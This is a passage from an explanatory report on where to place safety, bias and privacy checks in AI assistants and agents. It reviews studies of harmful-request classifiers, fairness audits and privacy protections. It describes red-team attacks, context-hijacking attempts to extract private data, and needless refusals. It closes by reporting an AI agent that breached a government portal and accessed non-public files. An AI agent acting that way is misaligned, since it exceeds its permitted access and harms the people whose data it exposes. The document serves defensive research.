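Refusals may be a better signal. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out participants who weren't really attacking the system. That threshold is at least 100 times the refusal rate for ordinary traffic. The testers could also keep trying for days. A real attacker would have to make the same attempts without the operator noticing and closing the account, although they could spread the attempts over several accounts.

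There is little published evidence on how well such reviews work, but the public test of Anthropic's first system gives some indication of how much people can gain by combining attempts. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, the best single submission answered five of the ten questions, and the best participant answered six across all their submissions. The difference is small, but the test rewarded finding one method that worked on every question, and someone who only wanted the information might combine partial answers more carefully.

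An account review comes after the commitment point for every answer it examines, but it can still be early enough to interrupt a project that needs several answers. If a user has received three parts of a long procedure, the operator can't take those back but can withhold the rest. When one answer is enough to cause the harm, the review may help investigators, but it comes too late to prevent anything.

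### Harm that arrives through a web page

An assistant with web access reads other people's pages as well as the user's prompt. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested how this affects safety. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages and gave them to eight open-weight models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 28.7% of the answers as at least partly harmful when the models had no page, and 47.1% when they fetched a relevant one.

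Even pages that argued against the harmful act made the answers more harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harmfulness rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with a page of warnings, but it didn't rise with pages on unrelated topics. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page brings out harmful knowledge the model already has, since the dangerous details in an answer were often absent from the page.

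The effect was much smaller in some closed models. Warning pages raised the average by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. All of these models are now old, so the size of the problem in current assistants is uncertain.

Nawal and colleagues tried checks at three points, each time with Llama Guard 3:

- Checking only the page flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly supported the harmful act and 18.8% of those that opposed it. A page check can't find details that only the model will add.
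- Checking the request and the page together flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, it flagged 35.0%.
- Checking the finished answer together with the request left 5.1% of all answers harmful, but it also flagged 21% to 25% of harmless ones.

The second result shows that the check relied mostly on the wording of the request. Some of the unflagged pairs may have been safe, because a plain summary of a page of warnings can be harmless. Finding out would require reading the summaries, which is an argument for checking answers. The third check caught most of the harm, but it raised too many false alarms for use in an ordinary assistant. Its input also included the openly harmful request, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work when the request looks neutral.

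Average harmfulness also depended on when the model fetched the page. It was 2.66 when the model received the harmful request and fetched the page in the same turn, and 2.44 when it had already fetched the page in an earlier turn. The researchers think a model is less likely to refuse once it has started acting on a request. If so, an agent should check a request before its first tool call and again after the page arrives.

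### Screen early, but decide on the exchange

The operator should refuse an openly malicious request before the model writes anything. The user loses little, since a refusal is the right response anyway, and the slight decline in OpenAI's controlled test suggests that trying to be helpful here carries some risk. Weapons instructions are also plausibly harmful enough to pass the earlier example's break-even point for a prompt check.

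Dual-use requests cause most of the difficulty. For these, the evidence favours starting the check at the prompt but basing the final decision on the prompt and answer together. The operator should also hold back text until the check has cleared it. Anthropic's first system stopped 1.17% of attacks too late, and stopping an answer doesn't undo what the user has already read. Holding back every complete answer would annoy users, but an operator could hold back a sentence or two by default and the whole answer once the first classifier has flagged the exchange. At the rate in Anthropic's traffic, about one request in eighteen would face the longer wait. No published study has tested this arrangement.

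There is weaker evidence on how much each check contributes. Anthropic tested a prompt check alone and both checks together, then replaced them with a larger exchange check. A cleaner experiment would compare three classifiers of the same size, one reading the prompt, one the answer and one both. Each would be set to refuse the same share of harmless science questions, and the same people would attack all three. Even the best classifier would miss something, since Ball and colleagues proved that in some settings no efficient filter can be perfect. Operators will therefore still need to review accounts after release.

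## Why is bias hard to catch in a finished answer?

A working recipe for a poison is dangerous in itself, so a good check can recognise it from one exchange. Bias is often harder to find, because the word covers two problems. One is stereotyping, which is visible in the text, as when a model assumes that a grandfather, rather than his grandson, is the one who can't use a phone. The other is unequal treatment, which is a difference between answers, as when a model suggests a lower salary for Anna than for Andrew though their records are identical. An answer check can find the stereotype if its developers trained it to do so, but it may miss the unequal treatment because Anna's salary can look reasonable without Andrew's for comparison.

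### Stereotypes in the text

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined twelve existing datasets into a collection of 46,781 texts and used about half of them for testing. Each model had to identify whether a text was biased and, if so, which of nine characteristics it targeted, such as gender, race or age. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for how well four models separated biased from unbiased texts in six of the datasets. Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 70B received written instructions and ten labelled examples similar to each text. The researchers fine-tuned two much smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-2 XL, on the other half of the collection.

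| Dataset | Content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | DeBERTa | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Hate speech | 90.1 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text | 84.1 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| RedditBias | Stereotypes | 67.0 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 79.7 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 35.9 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 74.5 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes in answers to questions | 16.8 | 73.7 | 94.7 | 91.1 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0.0 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

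Llama Guard matched the other models on hate speech but missed most of the stereotypes in BBQ and StereoSet. A general model found many of them without special training, so the text did contain evidence of bias. Llama Guard's failure is therefore partly due to what developers train guard models to find.

The fine-tuned models would probably do worse in practice. They were trained on other examples from the same datasets used to test them, and a perfect score on BEC-Pro suggests that its sentences follow an easily learned pattern. The models were also weaker on texts that target two groups at once, and DeBERTa wrongly flagged 22.5% of the unbiased texts. About 70% of the whole collection is biased, but if only 1% of a chatbot's answers contained a stereotype, about 96% of the answers flagged by a filter with DeBERTa's error rates would not contain one.

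A stereotype detector also needs to read the prompt. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab on a phone, and asks who was uncomfortable using it. Without further information, answering "the grandfather" relies on a stereotype, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. If the story said that the grandfather had struggled with the app, "the grandfather" would be correct. Only a check that reads the prompt along with the answer can tell these cases apart.

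### Two definitions of equal treatment

Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, distinguish fairness to individuals from fairness to groups. Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. It requires a model's output to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. If f is the model, x is the rest of the application, and a and a′ are two values of the attribute, then

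f(x, a) = f(x, a′).

Group fairness requires equal outcomes across groups. For a hiring tool, that could mean

P(recommended given group A) = P(recommended given group B).

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 70% of the applicants in one group and 60% of equally qualified applicants in another. It rejects 40 of every 100 people in the second group, but it would reject 30 of them even at the first group's rate. No single rejection therefore proves bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

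n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 350

applicants in each group. (The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.) If the rates were 70% and 68%, the auditor would need about 8,400 in each group. A large employer could collect that many, but a small one might never do so. Real groups also rarely have identical qualifications, so the auditor has to rule out other explanations for a gap.

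Counterfactual pairs avoid this last problem because both versions of an application are written with the same qualifications. Parziale and colleagues add that language models react so strongly to wording and context that statistics about whole groups are hard to interpret.

Pairs are harder to use when the output is free text, since two answers rarely match word for word even if the model is fair. Parziale and colleagues' testing tool, CAFFE, measures how similar the two answers are in meaning and fails the model if the score falls below a threshold. A threshold low enough to allow harmless rewording might also pass a pair of reference letters in which one praises Anna's warmth and the other praises Andrew's leadership.

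### What recent audits found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest of the recent audits, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. The models had to answer yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, made different decisions in just 1,396 pairs (5.8%). It favoured the White name in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, so the gap in interview rates was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check that this wasn't chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that agree and asks whether the rest split evenly. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other,

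χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186,

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. An auditor could have detected this gap with about 1,000 pairs. Without pairing, the same gap would take over 7,000 applicants in each group if the interview rate were around 70%.

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women. An audit designed only to find the traditional pattern of discrimination would have passed them all.

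A small gap can also hide many inconsistent decisions. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 3.01 points but changed its decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Even the steadiest of the later models changed its decision in 547. A model can therefore treat two groups equally on average and still fail the counterfactual test for hundreds of individuals. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, because swapping one White name for another might change a borderline decision too. Auditors should include such swaps as a baseline.

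Results also depend on which output an auditor measures. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups. They had five models estimate a salary for every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, although a single résumé could go either way. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, since a model might be more likely to recommend interviewing women and still suggest paying them less.

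Besides the names, the versions differed in their descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Keita and colleagues also tested 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes. The name, title and pronouns still raised the male estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers detected this effect, it explained a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions explained the rest.

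Differences in tone are harder to establish. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B 30 career-advice questions on behalf of eight identities. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often with younger men than with older women born in the US. This is weak evidence because the researchers ran 224 tests, comparing 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each model, and about 11 of those would look significant by chance. They present the findings as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests.

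An audit can also measure effects unrelated to identity. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and triage in which ties and the order of the options mattered about as much as the demographic effects. Auditors who show a model two candidates side by side should therefore test both orders.

### Can a model remove its own bias?

Asking a model to review its answer for bias seems like a cheap fix, but it can make the answer worse. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, tested this on eight benchmarks. Six of them measure bias or fairness, and the other two measure general ability in science and mathematics. The table shows average scores before and after self-correction, and the change on the six fairness benchmarks alone:

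| Model | First answer | After self-correction | Change | Change, fairness benchmarks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.4 | 63.7 | −6.7 | −8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 70.9 | −6.5 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.5 | 64.0 | −13.5 | −17.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3 | 42.8 | −9.5 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with Self-Debias training | 81.7 | 82.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

The losses on the fairness benchmarks were about as large as the overall losses or larger, so they don't just reflect worse performance in science and mathematics. There were exceptions, such as Llama's score on one test of stereotypes, which rose from 33.5 to 57.8.

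Feng and colleagues studied why correction fails by forcing models to begin their reasoning with a biased step, such as the claim that chief executives need to be dominant. In 12% to 33% of cases, the model then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", which the researchers took as a sign that it had detected the bias. Even then, it usually went on to justify the stereotype. The measure probably overstates how often models detect bias, because "but" has other uses.

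The same thing happens without a forced start, but less often. On 1,000 BBQ questions, Qwen3-8B made 89 errors, and its reasoning relied on a stereotype in 29% of them. A check for stereotypes in the reasoning trace would therefore have missed most of the errors.

Self-Debias, a training method that shows a model biased reasoning together with a fair correction, turned the 13.5-point loss into a small gain. Most of the benefit came before any review, because the training raised the average for first answers from 77.5 to 81.7. The examples of correction still mattered, since a version trained only to give fair answers directly fell from 78.3 to 44.2 after self-correction. An operator can't assume that a model that answers fairly can also review its answers well.

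Part of the loss may come from over-correction, in which a model avoids a conclusion that the evidence supports. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings*, showed this with Open-BBQ, an extension of BBQ that adds questions without fixed options. They told GPT-4o to remove bias from its answers. On multiple-choice questions about age that the text didn't answer, its bias score fell from 0.308 to 0, where 0 means no lean towards the stereotype. But on age questions that the text did answer, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 57.2%, and the model often said that nobody could tell.

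Liu and colleagues got better results with Composite Prompting, which has the model first decide whether the text contains the answer and stay neutral only if it doesn't. With this method, GPT-4o scored 99.4% on the answerable age questions and had a bias score of 0.011 on the unanswerable ones. It didn't work as well for GPT-3.5, whose accuracy on short-answer age questions fell from 90.6% to 60.6%. Still, the GPT-4o result suggests that a model should judge the evidence in the prompt before it answers, instead of applying a general instruction to be unbiased afterwards.

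### Do earlier remedies work better?

The most obvious early remedy is to hide the sensitive attribute from the model, but other details, known as proxies, can reveal it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) had five open models set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants, each in a Black and a White version. One test replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students are Black.

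The table shows the average gap in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A positive number means the Black applicant, or the Howard graduate, paid more.

| Model | Race stated, credit score only | Race stated, full finances | University stated, full finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
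| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Replacing race with the university reduced every gap but eliminated none. Command R changed its rate more often for the university (51% of applicants) than for race (35%). The two universities also differ in religion and reputation, so race may not explain the whole effect. But an applicant would have the same complaint if a lender charged more for a Howard degree, whatever the reason. In Keita and colleagues' study, hiding names and pronouns would likewise leave the part of the salary gap that comes from descriptive wording.

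Another remedy is to make the model use structured criteria, such as income, debts and the size of the loan. Adding these details narrowed the gap for three models and widened it for two. Structured criteria therefore don't guarantee equal treatment, but they still seem worth using because a lender needs them to make a sensible decision.

Instructions not to discriminate are less dependable. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts failed once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Cook and Kazinnik worry that prompts may hide bias without removing it. They instead used activation steering to counteract the influence of race, which reduced disparities by 70% at best but only 33% on average.

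Changes in training probably explain why newer models no longer favour White names, though Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023 and couldn't inspect how developers trained any of the models. In OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names to 0.61 in favour of Black names, and then to no significant difference. Other developers' recent models still favour Black names. Training appears to be the most effective early remedy, but checking whether it has gone too far requires measuring its effect on finished answers.

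### Filters can treat groups unequally too

A filter meant to prevent bias can introduce its own. Detoxification can damage text in minority dialects, as the tests of steering showed. Refusals can also depend on which group a request mentions.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for demeaning content, left a blank for the target, and filled it with each of 41 groups. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the models refused more often when the target was transgender people, Jews or Mexicans than when it was men, Taoists or Americans. Chi-square tests, which compare the observed counts with those expected if the group made no difference, showed significant differences by gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation in every model, except for gender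 in GPT-4o.

Abuse of a persecuted minority arguably does more damage, which may justify a model being stricter about it in borderline cases. But that is a poor reason to write an essay on why Canadians don't deserve senior jobs, as one model did after adding a disclaimer.

More protection from abuse can come with more needless refusals. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), for example, Llama-3-8B treated "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" as a request for something discriminatory and declined to respond. The paper also warns that raw refusal rates can mislead, because some groups appear more often in toxic test prompts than in harmless ones. After adjusting for this, it still found gaps between groups of up to 1.16% in Llama-3-8B and 2.16% in the model Teuken. Operators should therefore compare groups on both how much abuse of them a filter misses and how many harmless messages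 about them it blocks.

### When to look for bias

The best time to check for stereotypes is probably after the draft is complete and before the user sees it, because the same words can be a stereotype or a fact depending on the prompt. The check should use a classifier trained to find stereotypes. Even good classifiers raise many false alarms, so rewriting a flagged answer makes more sense than blocking it.

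Checking a single prompt or answer cannot reveal unequal treatment. Developers can instead test for it before deployment by running thousands of counterfactual pairs about invented people and judging the finished answers, so that no real applicant is harmed by any bias they find. They should repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the type of output changes, because the results for interviews and salaries differ so much.

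Some comparisons are also possible while the system is in use. An employer doesn't have to send each rejection as soon as the model produces it, so it can score everyone, compare the groups and investigate any gap before any applicant hears a decision. It could also run each application again with a different name and have a person review the application if the decision changes. At GPT-3.5's rate, the decision would change in about 6% of cases. None of these audits tested such a check, and it would miss bias that comes from the applicant's university or choice of words. A chatbot that gives salary advice has less time for such checks, because each user expects an answer within seconds.

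Aggregate audits after release are still necessary because real applications contain proxies that nobody thought to include in the test pairs. Complaints are a poor substitute because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't know how the tool treated everyone else, much like Shavell's cancer patient who can't trace the illness to its source. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. If an audit finds a problem while a job is still open, the employer can reconsider the people it rejected, but after the job is filled, it can usually offer them compensation at most.

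## Where should a privacy leak be stopped?

Like unequal treatment, a privacy leak can be hard to detect from the text alone. The words "she has epilepsy" are appropriate in a message to a patient's neurologist but may be a leak in an email to her employer. The best time to stop a leak also depends on where the information came from. The model may have memorised it during training or taken it from the conversation, a connected database or its stored memories of the user. Somebody may also have worked it out from details that look harmless, as when a shop guesses from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant.

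### Training a model that doesn't memorise

The simplest remedy for memorisation is deduplication, which means removing repeated documents from the training data. It helps because models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times. But a model can still memorise a document that appears only once, as Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*.

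Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is small, the same model would have been almost as likely without the example, so the model can't reveal much about it. To achieve this, developers limit how much each example can change the model at each training step, and then add random noise.

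*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy, using ε = 2. Ignoring δ, one training example can make any outcome of training at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy sometimes did.

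The guarantee protects a stretch of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times, and seven copies of the same stretch raise the factor from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which leaves almost no guarantee. A phone number that appears on dozens of web pages therefore gets little formal protection.

Private training also makes models worse. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and on one trivia test it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8 for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that private training also leads to more false statements. The researchers fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that it hadn't seen before, then had it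 write articles on those 124 topics. After ordinary fine-tuning, the real articles supported 37.7% of the model's claims. With differential privacy, this fell to 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, although the drop at ε = 16 could be chance.

Without any fine-tuning, the figure was 32.9%, so the model learned nothing measurable about these topics under the strictest setting. It filled the gaps in its knowledge with false claims. For a model that summarises medical records, it isn't clear that fewer leaks justify more errors.

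### Filters that block copying

A developer can instead let the model memorise text and stop it from reproducing it. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter called MemFree that does this as the model writes. Each time the model picks a token, MemFree checks whether the latest ten tokens appear in that order in an index of the training data. If they do, it sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The index is a Bloom filter, a compact structure that never misses a phrase stored in it but occasionally reports one that isn't there.

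MemFree blocks every exact copy of an indexed phrase, but the model often gets around it by accident. After copying ten tokens, it may make a change that a reader would hardly notice, such as swapping "and" for "&", adding a space or misspelling a word, and then carry on copying.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a similar filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot the opening of a well-known function from the video game Quake, and the filter stopped it from finishing. When they translated the variable names into French, Copilot completed the function with French names. In tests of other models, they found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near copies as well as exact ones.

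A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, but an account of someone's illness still exposes them if the punctuation changes. Short or rare facts can also escape detection. A phone number may take up fewer than ten tokens. In their main experiments, Ippolito and colleagues saved space by indexing only phrases that occurred at least ten times, so a home address that appeared on only one web page wouldn't be in the index.

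Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms that exact matches are a small part of the problem, since near copies were roughly 24 times as common. Google found no personal information in any of the memorised text. This is encouraging, but testing a sample of training passages is less demanding than a targeted attack on one person's data. Memorisation also persists in commercial products. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire copyrighted books almost word for word from one such product.

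### Why a scan for names and numbers isn't enough

Information in the model's context poses a different problem, because the model often needs it. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is the proper flow of information. Whether a flow is proper depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and why and on what terms it is shared.

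Suppose Maria has epilepsy and asks her assistant to write two messages, one booking an appointment with a neurologist and the other asking her employer for Thursday off. In both cases the assistant is the sender, Maria is the subject, and the information is her diagnosis, but the diagnosis belongs only in the message to the neurologist. A scan for names, phone numbers and medical terms would treat the diagnosis the same way in both messages, so it would get one of them wrong.

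A check also can't identify a leak from the recipient alone. If Maria were asking her employer for changes to her work because of her epilepsy, sharing the diagnosis would be appropriate there too. The check therefore needs information about the task as well as the message.

### Withholding what the task doesn't need

An assistant can't disclose data it never receives. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on this principle. Before the assistant contacts anyone, a separate model called a minimiser reads the user's task and personal data and selects only the data the task requires. The assistant has only that selection when it talks to the other party, such as a restaurant or recruiter. The minimiser never sees the other party's messages, so the other party can't influence what it selects.

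This protects against an attack called context hijacking, in which the other party invents circumstances that would justify disclosure. In one example, the other party claimed that aliens would attack the Earth unless the assistant revealed the user's age.

The researchers tested the system on 20 invented people, with questions about details such as their age, medication and religion. The table shows results for Gemini Ultra on the easier version of the test:

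| Arrangement | Needed details shared, ordinary questions | Private details protected, ordinary questions | Needed details shared, under attack | Private details protected, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sees everything | 98.9% | 94.4% | 98.2% | 45.2% |
| AirGapAgent | 88.7% | 97.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |

Whether withholding information is worthwhile depends on who is asking. For every 100 proper and 100 improper questions from an honest party, withholding prevents about 3 leaks and loses about 10 useful answers. When the other party is attacking, it prevents about 51 leaks and loses about 11 useful answers. An assistant that only deals with the user's own doctor may not need it, but one that talks to strangers probably does.

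The 96.7% figure is favourable, partly because Gemini Ultra was scored against labels it had supplied itself for what was proper to share. With three other models, AirGapAgent protected 87% to 92% of private details under attack. On the full set of questions, when Gemini Ultra had to write its answers instead of choosing from a list, the figure was 84%, compared with 31% without the minimiser.

The minimiser also needs a precise task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area, such as "recommend", instead of the specific task of recommending a film for the evening, protection on ordinary questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. A request such as "sort out my move" gives the minimiser little information about the task.

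### Memories that build up

Many assistants now store facts about the user and add them to later conversations, so the information they could leak keeps growing. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tested for such leaks with ten invented people, each with about 147 stored details and 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating with a landlord. GPT-5 labelled which details each task required and which would be improper to share. The researchers kept only clear cases, where the label was the same for people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns.

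The researchers generated five messages for each task and measured the share of details that the model improperly disclosed at least once and the share of needed details that it included.

| Model | Details improperly disclosed at least once | Needed details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
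| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

One message told a landlord that the user's nursing licence was suspended. Another gave a company's benefits office the case number of a divorce. The models usually chose the right general subject but included too much detail. The benefits office, for instance, needed to know about the divorce but not the case number.

These percentages count details that leaked at least once, not messages that contained a leak, so the risk grows with each message. If a model has a 1% chance of leaking a certain detail in each message, its chance of leaking it at least once in 40 messages is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of details after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one message per task. Checking one message at a time will underestimate this risk, and so will testing each task only once.

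Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced leaks but made the model leave out more of what the recipient needed. The choice of model seems to matter more than the instructions. GPT-5 included almost as many needed details as Qwen3 32B, with just over a third as many leaks, so privacy and usefulness don't always conflict. Leaks increased as the researchers added irrelevant private details to memory, while the share of needed details included stayed the same. This supports filtering memories before the model sees them.

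A developer can also make a model worse at protecting private information by accident. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as making a model more helpful, can lead it to share private memories in the wrong setting. For example, it might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers should repeat their privacy tests after every round of fine-tuning, even if the new training data has nothing to do with privacy.

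### Private information in reasoning traces

A reasoning model can leak private information in its reasoning trace as well as in its answer. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues told eight open reasoning models to replace private details with placeholders such as "<name>" while they reasoned. Seven used placeholders in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 used them in 5%. Private details appeared in 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model. Most of these leaks were simple repetition, since a model that has to decide whether to reveal someone's age tends to write the age down first.

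Private details in a reasoning trace can leak even if the operator hides the trace. On average, the models let some of their reasoning into the answer 5.6% of the time. An attacker who asked for the reasoning got at least one private detail that wasn't in the extracted instructions in about a quarter of cases.

When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without a leak rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces containing private details rose by about 12. Two of the three models also shared less of the information they should have shared, so the extra reasoning seems to have made them more cautious about everything.

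The researchers also tried removing private details from the trace before the model wrote its answer. This made answers about 3 points more private on average, but the share of needed details fell by about 8 points. The privacy gain was small partly because few leaks come from the model repeating its reasoning in the answer. In a sample of 100 leaky answers, that caused only about 9% of leaks, while the most common cause, at about 40%, was the model misunderstanding what the situation called for. The answer therefore needs checking even if the trace is clean, and an operator who shows users the trace has to check the trace too.

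### Training a model to judge what to share

Training models to reason better about disclosure may reduce these misunderstandings. Lan et al. (2025) did this in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, using only about 700 invented examples. The model lists which details the task requires and which it should withhold, then writes its message. Training rewards it for completing the task with appropriate information and penalises improper disclosures.

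Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports results on PrivacyLens, a separate test in which assistants use tools and write messages for a user. The maximum helpfulness score is 3.

| Model | Leaks, original model | Leaks, told to reason first | Leaks, after training | Helpfulness, original | Helpfulness, told to reason first | Helpfulness, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
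| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training reduced leaks by about a third for three of the models without making them much less helpful. It did nothing for Llama, which leaked least to begin with, perhaps because it was also the least helpful. Even the trained models leaked in 18% to 34% of cases, so this kind of training can leave fewer leaks for a later check to catch, but it can't replace that check.

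### Facts that nobody wrote down

A message can also reveal a fact without containing it. AirGapAgent sometimes withheld a user's name but left in an email address that made the name easy to guess. The risk is much greater when an agent combines several sources. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) gave four models tasks in which separate, harmless-looking fragments together pointed to a sensitive conclusion. The models' answers leaked the conclusion 89.4% of the time without reasoning and 81.4% with it. Reasoning makes a model better at combining fragments, which may be why some conclusions appeared only in the reasoning trace.

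An answer check can find a conclusion of this kind if the model writes it out, but an answer can also leak private information without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can guess better than chance whether a certain memory, such as a pregnancy, was in the model's context, even when the answer never mentions it. The memory slightly changes what the model writes about other things.

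A scan for repeated text can't catch that. Withholding the memory can prevent the leak, because the model can't base its answer on something it never received. But withholding it won't help if the remaining memories include prenatal vitamins and a search for cots, which together suggest a pregnancy. A minimiser therefore has to consider what the selected details reveal in combination.

### Withhold first, or check the message?

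The earlier information argument favours checking the finished message, but it assumes the best possible checker. A real checker can be fooled, and here the extra text may come from an attacker. A checker that reads the story about the aliens might be misled by it. An operator can reduce this risk by showing the checker only the user's task, the recipient and the outgoing message, not what the other party wrote.

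Few studies directly compare the two approaches. The closest is *1-2-3 Check* (2025), which divides privacy work among several agents and varies what information passes between them. Its best arrangement with GPT-4o reduced leaks by 18% on one benchmark and 19% on another. The paper also reports that when an early stage misses private information, the mistake can carry through to the final output. A later stage should therefore check the message itself instead of relying on an earlier label.

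A better test would give the same assistant the same tasks with a minimiser alone, a message check alone, and both. Researchers would tune each arrangement to share the same proportion of needed details, then compare how much each leaks to honest and hostile recipients. Without such a test, it's hard to know how much of AirGapAgent's advantage comes from acting early and how much from keeping the attacker's text away from the decision.

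### Checks before an agent acts

Each of an agent's actions has its own commitment point, so a check on its final report comes too late if it has already emailed Maria's diagnosis to her employer. A database query can itself be a leak if the agent has no right to the records, whatever it writes afterwards. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 and accessed non-public files. OpenAI found the activity in August and told the government on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

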